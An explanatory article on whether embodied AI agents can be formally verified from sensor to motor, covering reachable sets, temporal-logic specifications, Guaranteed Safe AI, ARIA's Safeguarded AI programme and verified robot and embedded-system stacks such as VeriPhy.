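# Verifying embodied AI agents from sensor to motor: what can be proved and what stands in the way

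## How an embodied agent works and what a proof about it involves

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in a physical environment through a robot or vehicle, such as a household robot, a warehouse arm or a self-driving car. Many agents now also take instructions in ordinary language, which large neural networks turn into movement. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It developed mainly around software and digital circuits. Whole-chain verification would prove that an embodied agent's sensing, reasoning and motor control together satisfy the requirement in every case that the proof's model covers.

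A simple errand is enough to explain the parts of an embodied agent. A person in a living room asks a robot to bring a glass of water without hitting anyone. The robot has wheels, one arm and a few cameras, and the kitchen is round a corner.

### From camera image to motor current

The cycle starts with an image. Robot cameras typically deliver about thirty images a second, and many also measure the distance to each point in view. Software uses the images and readings from sensors in the joints to compute a state estimate, which gives the estimated position and speed of the robot, the glass and the person.

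Some parts of that estimate can be much older than others. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, ran such software on several robots, including one for homes and workplaces. They allow seconds to minutes for updating a map that labels rooms and objects, which is fast enough for finding the kitchen but too slow for avoiding a person who steps round the corner. In their navigation task, an obstacle came into view only after the robot had turned. One widely used mapping program updated too slowly for the robot to avoid a collision, so they switched to another that can update about ten times faster.

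Next, a language model takes the request and a description of the scene and writes a plan in words, with steps such as "go to the kitchen", "pick up the glass" and "carry it to the person". This is the slow stage. For the robot system in *HiMe* (2026), the median planner call took between 6 and 7 seconds with models on local hardware and about 39 seconds with GPT-4o over a remote connection. The system calls its planner only when it needs a new plan, and the fast control loop runs separately.

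Another program turns "pick up the glass" into motion commands, such as a target angle for every joint. *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's own account of its humanoid robot, reports 200 sets of joint targets a second. At the next level down, a small neural network handles balance and contact and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. Drive electronics then regulate the current in each motor, commonly correcting it several thousand times a second or more. The current sets the torque, which moves the arm.

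Each movement of the arm or wheels changes what the agent senses next. Engineers call this a closed loop. If the robot turns left to avoid a chair, a person may drop out of the camera's view, and the next state estimate has to be made without a current image of them. A small error can shrink on the following cycle if the new image reveals it, or grow if the robot has driven somewhere its software handles badly.

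The rates above come from different machines, but the differences in speed are real. During one seven-second planner call, a layer running at 1,000 commands a second issues 7,000 commands, and a person at walking pace covers nine or ten metres. The planner is therefore too slow to keep the robot from hitting anyone. It can only choose a route that makes collisions easier or harder for the faster layers to prevent.

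### A pipeline of modules, or one network

Engineers build the part between camera and motor in two main ways. The older one is a modular pipeline. A perception module produces the state estimate, a language model plans, a set of skills (routines such as "grasp" or "drive to") carries out the steps, and a controller drives the motors. In some systems the language model writes a short program instead of a list of steps. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) describes the functions that such a program may call to outline the glass in the image, estimate its position, choose a grasp and close the gripper. Engineers can read what passes between the modules, so if the robot reaches for the wrong object, they can inspect both the position estimate and the plan.

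Language-model modules slow an embodied agent down. *Generative AI in Embodied Systems* (Wan, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured fourteen modular systems and found that one step of a long task took 10 to 30 seconds on average, with about 70% of that time spent in the language-model modules. Those systems used models of the GPT-4 generation, but *AgenticCache* (2026) still attributes over 70% of runtime to language-model planning queries. When Wan and colleagues switched off the low-level execution module, the language model had to handle the fine control itself, and the tasks failed. That result is now dated, since *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to recent studies in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, generates robot actions directly, though its repeated reasoning makes each decision slow and costly.

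The newer design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA: a large neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. It is the best-known kind of end-to-end policy, meaning one learned network that maps sensor data to actions. (End-to-end verification is a different matter. The word "end-to-end" describes how engineers built the policy and implies nothing about what anyone has proved.) Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, write the policy as

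$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)$$

This is a probability distribution over a short run of upcoming actions *a*, given the recent observations *o* (camera images and joint positions) and a context *C*, which in the simplest case is the instruction. The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A vision-language model processes the images and text, and a smaller network, the action expert, produces the commands. The action expert often starts from random noise and refines it into commands over a few steps, so the same image and instruction can lead to slightly different motions.

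The sequence of actions is called a chunk, and it gives a VLA what *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robustness benchmark, describes as two clocks. In one of the benchmark's configurations, the arm carries out an action every 50 milliseconds and corrects each one against its own measured position. But the network runs only once every eight actions, or every 400 milliseconds, in which time a person walking covers more than half a metre.

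The minimum length of that gap depends a good deal on hardware. *UniFS* (2026) reports that end-to-end control with large backbones runs at only 1 to 10 cycles a second. *Act with Intent* (2026) reports that on a current data-centre chip, a query takes 24 milliseconds for one popular VLA, π0.5, and 56 for another, GR00T N1.7, which would allow considerably more cycles a second. But household robots don't carry data-centre hardware, and running the model remotely adds network delay. Pohland and colleagues found that a few tens of milliseconds of extra latency can cut manipulation accuracy by over 10%.

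Most VLAs are small compared with chatbots. In *Analysis of Multi-Client Inference Techniques for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), de Lasa, Mofayezi and colleagues list π0.5 at 3 billion parameters plus 300 million for the action expert, GR00T N1.7 at 2 billion plus 1 billion, and the compact VLA-Adapter at 0.5 billion plus 100 million. The π0.7 model has about 5 billion in total. ScaleVLA, which Yu and colleagues published in November 2026, is an exception, with a backbone of 552 billion parameters. It needs four data-centre chips and takes a median of 216 milliseconds per chunk in simulation. Even the small VLAs are large for neural-network proof methods, which become slower and less precise as networks grow.

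In practice the two designs overlap. A VLA rarely controls motor current directly. In *HAF-VLA* (2026), a system for humanoids, the model sends commands for walking and for the waist to separate learned controllers, and commands for the arms, hands and head to ordinary position controllers. A second model that does the planning can also send π0.7 its next step as text, such as "open the fridge door". The first version of Figure's Helix also had two levels, but they did not communicate in text. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model running 7 to 9 times a second sent a single list of numbers to an 80-million-parameter policy running 200 times a second. This makes it harder to prove something about the robot, because a written step has a meaning to check but nobody has defined what a correct list of numbers would be.

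### Testing and proving

Engineers usually check whether the robot is safe by running the errand a few hundred times, in simulation or in a flat, and counting the failures. The result holds for cases like those tested, but may not hold for others. ScaleVLA, for example, succeeded in 96.1% of runs on a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, but in 45.1% when Yu and colleagues altered the objects or the surroundings without retraining it. Tests can also leave out some cases entirely. According to *LIBERO-RIG*, objects in the simulator used for these tasks do not move on their own, so no number of runs would have included a person walking into the arm's path.

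A proof covers all cases in a model. The model is a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings, and the proof is worth exactly as much as that description. For the errand, it has four ingredients. The state *x* holds the positions and speeds of robot, glass and person. A sensor function *h* gives the image for each state. The policy π gives the action for each image. The dynamics *f* give the next state:

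$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\ \pi(h(x_t, v_t)),\ w_t\big)$$

Here *v* stands for sensor noise and *w* for everything else outside the robot's control, such as a slippery floor or the person's next step. The proof has to hold for every starting state in a given set and for every *v* and *w* within given limits.

A proof also needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. It should describe the world rather than the robot's records. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes on empty air while the controller logs a completed movement and the planner logs no errors. The robot would satisfy a specification that mentioned only the logs, but would correctly fail one that required the gripper to be holding the glass.

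To check "never hit anyone", one can compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get into from the given starting states. Say the robot is driving straight at a person who stands still. The camera measures the distance as 2 metres, give or take 10 centimetres. The robot's speed is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres a second, and the next image arrives in 0.4 seconds. In that time the robot covers between 16 and 24 centimetres, so the distance left is between 1.66 and 1.94 metres. This range is the reachable set for this step, and it doesn't include zero, so in this model the robot hits nobody before the next image. That result holds only if the person stands still. If the person may also walk towards the robot or away from it at up to 1.5 metres a second, the set widens to between 1.06 and 2.54 metres.

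For a real robot, the exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler and larger set that certainly contains it. In the example, a tool might round outwards to between 1.0 and 2.6 metres. If the larger set contains no collision, neither does the exact set. If the larger set does contain a collision, the check is inconclusive, because the collision may lie in the part that the rounding added. A robot that always stops five centimetres short of the person could therefore still fail the check.

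A method that errs only in this direction is sound, meaning that it may fail to decide a case but never classifies an unsafe one as safe. In the errand example, a sound method may fail to verify a robot that would never have hit anyone, but it will not verify one that could hit someone in the model.

When the requirement actually fails, some methods produce a counterexample, a specific sequence of events that violates the specification. For example, the person might step out from behind the fridge door just after the camera has taken its picture, and the robot might roll into their foot as it carries out the rest of its chunk. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find a counterexample. Model checking explores every possible execution of a model with discrete states, and either confirms that the specification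 holds or finds a counterexample. Falsification only searches for a counterexample. It can handle much more complicated systems, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that there isn't one.

Engineers can use either kind of result before the robot moves. A proof can also be about a component that runs while the robot operates, such as a shield, which replaces an unsafe proposed action with a safe one.

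### Always, eventually, until

"Never hit anyone" and "bring the water" are requirements about a whole course of events. Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. It uses statements that are true or false at each moment. For the errand, these are *hit* (the robot is striking someone), *upright* (the glass is upright) and *delivered* (the person has the glass). Operators specify when the statements must be true. "Always", written □, requires a statement to hold now and at every later moment. "Eventually", written ◇, requires it to hold now or at some later moment. "Until", written 𝒰, requires one statement to hold at every moment until a second becomes true, and requires the second to become true at some point.

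The whole errand then fits on one line:

$$\Box\,\neg\textit{hit}\ \wedge\ \Diamond\,\textit{delivered}\ \wedge\ (\textit{upright}\ \mathcal{U}\ \textit{delivered})$$

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The formula requires that the robot never strike anyone, that the person eventually get the glass, and that the glass stay upright until then. The second requirement is redundant, because "until" already requires the delivery to take place, but without it a reader could easily miss that a delivery is required. The delivery requirement matters because a robot that stayed in its charging dock all day would satisfy "never hit anyone".

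The operators can also be combined. "Always eventually" means that something keeps happening forever, and Manganaris and colleagues use it for an office robot that must keep returning to two rooms. "Eventually" on its own sets no deadline, so a glass of water that arrives months later still satisfies the formula.

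## What it means to verify the whole chain as a unit

A whole-chain proof establishes one claim about the closed loop, and the claim refers to two sets. *I* contains the starting states that the proof covers. For the errand, these are all the positions of robot, glass and person from which the robot may set off. *E* contains the possible behaviours of the environment. Each behaviour *e* is a full history of the sensor noise *v* and the disturbances *w*, with a value of each for every step. A starting state *x*₀ and a history *e* together determine the trajectory τ, the sequence of states that follows. With φ for the specification, the claim is

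$$\forall x_0 \in I,\ \forall e \in E:\quad \tau(x_0, e) \models \varphi$$

The sign ∀ means "for every" and ⊨ means "satisfies". A single counterexample makes the claim false.

If the agent runs on a VLA, *e* must also include the random noise from which the action expert starts, because nobody controls it. The starting state must also include the instruction, because a proof for "bring a glass of water" does not cover "bring the kettle".

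*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a model of the world, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs. An engineer can check "never command more than 20 newton-metres" from the network alone, but a proof of "never hit anyone" must also include where the arm goes and where the person is.

### How much depends on I, E and the specification

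Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a textbook example that fits into a single formula. A car at position *x* approaches a stop sign at position *m* with speed *v*. It can brake at a rate *b*, accelerate at a rate *A*, and choose again at least every ε seconds. The set *I* contains the states from which the car could still stop in time by braking at once, which means v² ≤ 2b(m − x). The specification is that the car never passes the sign. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

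$$2b(m-x) \ \geq\ v^2 + (A+b)(A\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon v)$$

This inequality holds exactly when the car could accelerate for the full ε seconds and still stop in time. Take a car at 10 metres a second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, accelerates at 2, and chooses between the two every half second. It needs 10 metres to stop, and it may accelerate only if the sign is at least 17.35 metres away. Under these conditions the car provably never passes the sign, however many choices it makes.

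Small changes are enough to make the theorem no longer apply to the real car. A car 9 metres from the sign at that speed is not in *I*. If a wet road halves the braking, the car needs 20 metres to stop, so from 17.35 metres it would overrun the sign even if it braked at once. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to a car with better brakes. Like the robot in its charging dock, a car that never moves satisfies the specification. The formula also treats the position of the sign as known. Fulton and colleagues note that a real car has to work out that position from its sensors, so the proof covers the controller but not the camera.

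For a household robot, people are probably the hardest part of *E*. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They suggest that the model instead specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, without predicting which are likely, and that the proof hold for every behaviour in the set. For the errand, the set might contain every path a person could take at up to 1.5 metres a second. The proof would then not cover a child who runs at 4 metres a second. The engineers could widen the set to include such a child, but the robot might then have to stand still near every doorway and might never deliver the water.

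If *E* is wide enough, the claim is false for every robot, because a person can always run into a robot that has already stopped (if the specification counts this as a hit). Contradictory assumptions leave *E* empty, which makes the claim true of every robot, however dangerous.

Reality may also leave *E* while the robot is working. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that if the model is wrong with probability at most *p* at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million and the robot acts every 50 milliseconds, that probability is at least 98.8% for a ten-minute errand and at least 56% for an eight-hour day.

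### Results that resemble whole-chain verification

Proving each module correct separately does not prove that the whole robot is safe. Suppose engineers have proved that the camera software locates a person to within 10 centimetres in a lit room, and that the motion software avoids anyone whose position it has to within 5 centimetres. Both proofs are correct, but the robot can still hit someone because the camera software's error may exceed 5 centimetres. Differences in meaning are harder to notice than differences in numbers. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that an error in translating between modules can satisfy the format of an interface and still invalidate the reasoning that follows. For example, a position might arrive in the right format but describe where the person stood half a second ago. Engineers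 usually find such gaps with contracts, which pair a module's assumptions with its guarantees.

Extensive testing gives a different kind of evidence. If a car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, Dalrymple and colleagues infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is a little generous, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. They also note that the result depends on conditions staying the same, which they may not, because other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles after getting used to them.

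Fulton and colleagues write that under a purely statistical approach, even a slight modification requires complete recertification. Retraining a network also invalidates earlier proofs about it. But according to Zheng and colleagues, engineers may not have to verify the complete system again if they can show that the new component meets the same contract and interface requirements as the old one.

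A runtime monitor checks the robot against a rule while it operates, so it covers only the current run. A monitor for *hit* raises the alarm only after the robot has struck someone, unless it can predict what will happen. No monitor can detect that "eventually *delivered*" has failed, because the glass might still arrive. Zheng and colleagues list other properties that a monitor cannot check directly, such as those that depend on hidden physical states or take too long to evaluate. An alarm also needs a safe response. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a moving car's controller is dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup. A whole-chain proof can include a monitor and its backup controller, but the monitor does not replace the proof.

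In cryptographic proof of execution, the operator of a neural network publishes a fingerprint of the network's parameters. With each output, the operator supplies a short proof that the network with this fingerprint computed that output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the network, and zero-knowledge techniques let them do so without seeing the parameters. This method is easy to confuse with safety verification because both produce what is called a proof about a neural network.

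Suppose the robot's network mistakes a glass door for an open doorway and commands the robot to drive through. The cryptographic proof would correctly confirm that the network issued that command. The proof would be just as valid if someone had fed the network a forged image. It covers one completed computation and does not check the output against a specification, so it is not evidence that the output was safe.

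The technique could still help connect a safety proof to a particular robot. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann notes that people who did not produce a verification need good reason to trust that it applies to the system in front of them. She names zero-knowledge proofs among the relevant fields but thinks adapting them will take more work. A fingerprint could, for instance, confirm that the network in the robot is the one the engineers verified.

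### Six premises

The argument that whole-chain verification is feasible has six premises. Whether they hold depends on the robot and the task, so all six may hold in a fenced-off warehouse, while several may fail in a family kitchen.

| Premise | What would make it fail |
|---|---|
| A specification exists. | Every formula that anyone can write allows some behaviour that people would call a violation. |
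| Engineers can model the sensor readings. | The real camera produces images that the sensor model excludes. |
| Tools can bound each neural network. | The bounds are too loose to exclude a violation, or the computation takes too long to finish. |
| The language step has a formal meaning. | The formula that comes out of "bring the water" differs from what the person meant. |
| The parts fit together. | One module guarantees less than the next module assumes. |
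| The running machine matches the model. | The hardware, the software or the surroundings do something that the model excludes. |

The specification premise becomes weaker as the requirement has to cover more. Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing specifications as routine in automated controller design, where a typical specification requires a system to stay within a safe region. Broad requirements are much harder to specify. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports that participants in a seminar in Shonan, Japan, concluded that "avoid collisions" is far too weak a requirement for an autonomous system.

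However, looking at the whole system can make the specification easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that one can formalise safety for a vehicle without formalising correct object detection. For example, a specification can require that the car hit no pedestrians without defining which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian.

Whether the premise about neural networks can be proved depends partly on the network's size. In a talk at the Shonan seminar, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University said that current methods can analyse networks with around 100 million parameters. The compact VLA-Adapter, at about 600 million, is six times that size, and π0.5 is 33 times that size. Researchers have also worked mostly on image classification, and Johnson expects the layer types in VLAs to bring new technical problems. He proposed starting with small open language models, such as one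 with 135 million parameters. Verifying a VLA may become possible one day, but no current VLA mentioned so far is small enough for current methods.

The language premise can fail without any visible error. Zheng and colleagues describe how a model may write a formal specification that is internally consistent but misses the intended requirement. A proof tool would then verify the wrong requirement. For example, if the translation of "bring the water" requires only that a glass arrive, the robot could bring an empty one.

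A machine can fail even when the proof about its software is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by compromising the physical properties of the hardware. As a remedy, they describe extending the proofs to the hardware through a hierarchy of simple sensors, actuators and processors, each with its own physics-based proof and a protocol that reveals tampering.

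Earlier lists of obstacles were shorter. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) names five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling the system, building computational engines that scale, and designing systems to be correct by construction. Most of these correspond to a premise in the table, but the paper does not treat the language step as a separate challenge.

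Fulton and colleagues identify three assumptions that limited the verification techniques of their time. The first is that a symbolic description of the world is available in advance, such as the positions of all relevant obstacles to within some error. The second is that there is a complete model of how every agent, including other drivers, makes decisions. The third is that the equations of motion are accurate enough to predict the effect of each action.

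Fulton and colleagues nevertheless called pessimism about formal methods "premature". In their system, FOSSIL, a network learns to play the Atari game Road Runner from the screen image. A separate program finds the car and the coyote by matching small picture templates, and a logical monitor blocks actions that would break the safety rules. Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that FOSSIL cannot ensure that the template matching is robust, so the assumption that the monitor receives correct positions remains unproved even for a simple video game. In experiments they describe as exploratory, an extended version learned the effects of its own actions and arrived at better constraints than the designers had supplied. The paper predates VLAs, and its proposals do not involve a language model.

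### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues make the most ambitious case for proof. They define a family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI, in which every system has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model should include all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and where feasible it should include too many effects rather than too few.

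The definition is broader than whole-chain verification because it also includes bounds on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. They consider levels 8 and above strong. Whole-chain verification needs at least level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure, and that bound must be zero.

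World models have their own scale, which runs from no model at all, through trained simulators, to models formally verified as sound abstractions of physics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research topic but describes such abstractions as still "challenging to construct".

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to argue for theory over testing alone. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory, but bridge engineers also rely on generous safety margins, and a bridge doesn't have to interpret images or instructions.

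One of their own examples is a household robot. Its specification is in plain English: the robot should clean, organise and fetch things, and navigate safely around people, "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The world model consists of the variety of homes and tasks and the constraints on the robot. A proof tool couldn't use either description as it stands. The example names what a proof would need but doesn't supply it, so it can't show that the specification premise holds for a home.

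Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex for any sufficiently accurate model. They first reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, with a correspondingly weaker guarantee. That seems right, but the guarantee may become too weak to be useful. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This may hold for the loss-of-control scenarios they have in mind, but it helps less with a household robot, which can hurt someone through clumsiness alone.

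Their most general answer is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. I think this is their best point, because an engineer can dispute a written assumption about walking speed much more easily than one hidden in a choice of test cases. But it leaves open whether anyone can write down all the necessary assumptions.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

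The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this line of research with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. According to Ammann, under its original 2024 thesis the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

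The programme has since changed direction. ARIA had earmarked £18 million for developing machine-learning systems that could use its proof tools. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says it cancelled that part because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA put the money into the tools instead. Ammann, who is now programme director, says the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

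The change matters for robots because ARIA also dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. First-phase projects continue to their scheduled end, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The main focus is now cybersecurity. As of December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team then attacks the software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Ammann's thesis still includes robotics in human environments, but only in an appendix of possible applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

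ARIA's reasons concern the speed of AI progress and where money would have most effect, and Dalrymple adds that feedback is much faster in information technology. None of this is evidence that whole-chain proof is impossible, but it does mean that the programme will probably end without settling the question for household robots.

### The case that it is intractable

Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, a research agenda from a programme at the AAAI'26 conference. They call end-to-end verification "computationally intractable" and propose reasoning about modules and their contracts instead. They also say that goals such as "do not harm humans" are often too ambiguous to formalise precisely, and that individual pixels and neural activations have no clear meaning that a requirement could refer to.

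The remark about intractability is only part of a sentence and has no proof or citation. It is plausible for a large robot. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has roughly 10 to the power of 362,500 possible values, so checking images one at a time is infeasible. But proof tools work on whole sets of inputs, so this number alone doesn't show that verification is intractable. Small systems can be verified. The October 2026 paper by Zheng and colleagues cites a safety verification of an emergency braking system that combined a neural controller with a model of the vehicle.

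That paper makes a narrower claim, that building and verifying a faithful single model of the complete system is "generally intractable". It shares four authors with the AAAI agenda and grew out of the Shonan seminar, which one of those four helped to organise, so it is not independent support for the agenda. The seminar's participants also judged full verification of realistic machine-learning pipelines to be infeasible. These judgements deserve weight because they come from people who work on verification, but nobody has derived them from a theorem about robots.

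The two camps disagree less than the word "intractable" suggests, because the definition of whole-chain verification doesn't prescribe a method. A modular proof establishes exactly the claim at the start of this section if every module's guarantee covers what the next module assumes and the guarantees together imply the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend compositional reasoning too.

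A practical difference remains for robots that run on a single VLA. Such a network has no obvious internal boundary at which to state a contract, so the modular approach largely means building a different robot. Zheng and colleagues accept this in their October paper, where large models help describe the scene and propose plans but do not directly control the machine.

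## Complete proofs for machines without neural networks

For machines without neural networks, engineers can carry a proof from a model of the physics to the code on the hardware. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) did this for a small wheeled robot with *VeriPhy*, a chain of software tools that takes a safety proof about a model and produces machine code to which the proof still applies.

### A robot in a corridor

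The robot drives down a corridor and must not hit whatever is in front of it. Its model has three changing quantities: the distance *d* to the obstacle, the speed *v*, and the time *t* since the controller last ran. It also has two constants, the top speed *V* and the longest time ε between two runs of the controller. At each run the controller may stop the robot. If *d* is at least εV, it may instead choose any speed up to *V*. The robot then keeps that speed until the next run. The theorem is

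$$d \geq 0 \,\wedge\, V \geq 0 \,\wedge\, \varepsilon \geq 0 \ \rightarrow\ [(\textit{ctrl};\ \textit{plant})^*]\ d \geq 0$$

*ctrl* is the controller's choice and *plant* is the movement that follows. The star repeats the two any number of times, and the square brackets mean that *d* ≥ 0 holds after every possible run. The whole formula means that a robot that starts in front of the obstacle never drives through it.

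The proof depends on the inequality *d* ≥ *v*(ε − *t*), which means the robot can keep its present speed until the controller's next run without reaching the obstacle. The inequality is true when the controller has just chosen a speed, because *t* is then zero and *d* is at least ε*V*. While the robot drives, both sides shrink at the same rate *v*, so the inequality stays true. Since *t* never exceeds ε, the right-hand side is never negative, so *d* isn't either. If the controller stops the robot, *d* doesn't change.

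The argument can be checked with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for models that mix discrete choices with continuous motion. For models this simple, it usually finds the whole proof once someone has supplied the key inequalities. The real robot moves at up to 25 centimetres a second and its controller runs at least every 220 milliseconds, so it may drive only if it has at least 5.5 centimetres of free space ahead.

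### From the model to machine code

The model allows any speed up to *V*, but a real controller must choose one. VeriPhy lets an unverified program choose it and derives two monitors from the model to check the result. The control monitor accepts a proposed speed if it is zero, or if it is at most *V* and *d* is at least εV. Otherwise the robot stops, which is provably safe in the model.

The plant monitor compares the next sensor reading with the model ("plant" is the engineers' word for the physical system under control). It requires

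$$0 \leq t^+ \leq \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad d^+ \geq v(\varepsilon - t^+)$$

where the plus signs mark the new readings. If this fails, the world has done something that the model excludes. The program then raises an alarm and can only attempt a best-effort response, because the theorem no longer applies.

That alarm may come too late, because the model treats the obstacle as stationary and the monitor detects a moving one only when the safety distance is gone. Suppose the robot is driving at full speed and a person 40 centimetres away walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second. After 0.2 seconds the gap is 5 centimetres. The plant monitor accepts this gap because it requires only half a centimetre. The control monitor then stops the robot, but the person covers the remaining 5 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, long before the next reading.

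The next step replaces real numbers with numbers a computer can store. The program measures distance in whole micrometres and represents each value by an interval that is certain to contain it. If two intervals overlap, comparing them may give "unknown", which the program treats as a failed check. Rounding can therefore make the robot stop unnecessarily, but it can't make the program accept an unsafe speed. Bohrer and colleagues proved this in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

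Finally, a verified compiler for the language CakeML translates the program into instructions for an ARM or x64 processor. The finished theorem is that a robot running these instructions is in a safe state as long as the program reports no violation and doesn't run out of memory, and the sensors and motors behave as specified.

In one test, Bohrer and colleagues used a faulty controller that jumped to top speed close to the obstacle. The control monitor intervened about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. That gap is smaller than the sensor's largest error, so the assumptions about sensors and motors matter a good deal.

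| The proof assumes | Measured on the robot | How the engineers dealt with the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The distance reading is exact. | It can be off by 3 cm either way. At the typical range of 2 metres the sensor detects about 94% of obstacles. | They left a margin of about 3 cm, which also has to cover the motors. |
| The robot stops at once. | It needs about 2.5 cm to stop from top speed. | They built this distance into the sensor reading. |
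| The controller runs often enough. | One cycle takes 180 to 220 milliseconds. | The plant monitor checks the time in every cycle. |

A margin doesn't help if the sensor misses an obstacle altogether, because the reading is then far too large and both monitors may accept it. The proof also assumes that the drivers pass on correct values and that the unverified controller can't overwrite the monitors' memory. Users have to write the drivers themselves, following a specification of about 150 lines. The proof doesn't cover hardware faults either, because the compiler's theorem assumes that the processor executes instructions correctly.

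Much of the effort went into parts that engineers can reuse for other robots. Bohrer and colleagues added about 7,000 lines of proof to an existing formalisation of 15,000 lines. The safety proofs for the generated programs have around 200,000 steps, and a verified checker can recheck the corridor robot's proof in 6.5 seconds. For another machine, engineers only need to prove the new model safe, and the remaining steps are automated. The team also generated programs for a train controller and for a robot that controls its acceleration. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work extended the approach to robots that follow waypoints and made execution more robust.

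### Why the proofs join

VeriPhy uses three theorem provers, but the result is still a single chain. This works because the model, the program and the machine code each have a formal meaning, a mathematical definition of everything they can do. If each name stands for the set of possible behaviours, the chain is roughly

$$\text{machine code} \subseteq \text{program} \subseteq \text{model} \subseteq \text{safe behaviour}$$

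Each inclusion is a separate theorem, and together they imply that the machine code behaves safely. The correctness proof of a verified compiler establishes the first inclusion for every program it compiles. CompCert is such a compiler for C. According to the survey *Proof Scores* (2025), CompCert's proof establishes that the executable code behaves exactly as the definition of C prescribes for the source program.

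Correct proofs about neighbouring parts may not combine into a proof of the whole system, as with the camera and motion software in the errand. A compiler's theorem might apply only to programs that never read past the end of a list, while the proof about the program treats such a read as harmless. In an MIT doctoral thesis, Erbsen (2023) therefore recommends defining each interface once in a proof assistant and proving the parts on both sides against that definition. The final theorem should then not mention the internal interfaces, so people who rely on it don't have to trust them.

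*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) extends such a chain down to the processor. The device switches a lightbulb in response to commands that arrive over Ethernet. *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team first built it from a commercial microcontroller and ordinary C code. They then wrote a new processor and new software in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), and showed that the new processor worked with the conventional software and the new software worked with the conventional processor.

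A single machine-checked proof covers the finished system's application, device drivers, compiler and processor. It establishes functional correctness, meaning that the device does what its specification requires. Erbsen and colleagues write that earlier attempts simplified the task with invented instruction sets or unrealistic input and output. This system uses RISC-V, an instruction set that commercial chips also use.

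The proof doesn't cover the Ethernet card or the bulb. It covers the processor only as a design, so an overheated chip or a flipped bit in memory can still cause a failure. The device also doesn't measure distances or move anything, so the proof needs no model of physics. Even so, Erbsen calls the wider project, which includes later case studies, a "several-year, several-person" exploration.

One of the later systems is a server that accepts only authenticated commands. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* specifies it in terms of machine code, network packets and the mathematics of its encryption. The team used quite different languages and proof methods for different layers and combined the results into one theorem. They report that productivity varied widely between the methods.

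A verified operating-system kernel could remove another of VeriPhy's assumptions. The kernel is the part of the operating system that manages memory and divides processor time among programs. seL4, a small verified kernel, guarantees that programs can affect each other only through permitted channels. Running VeriPhy's monitors and the unverified controller as separate programs on such a kernel would protect the monitors' memory from the controller.

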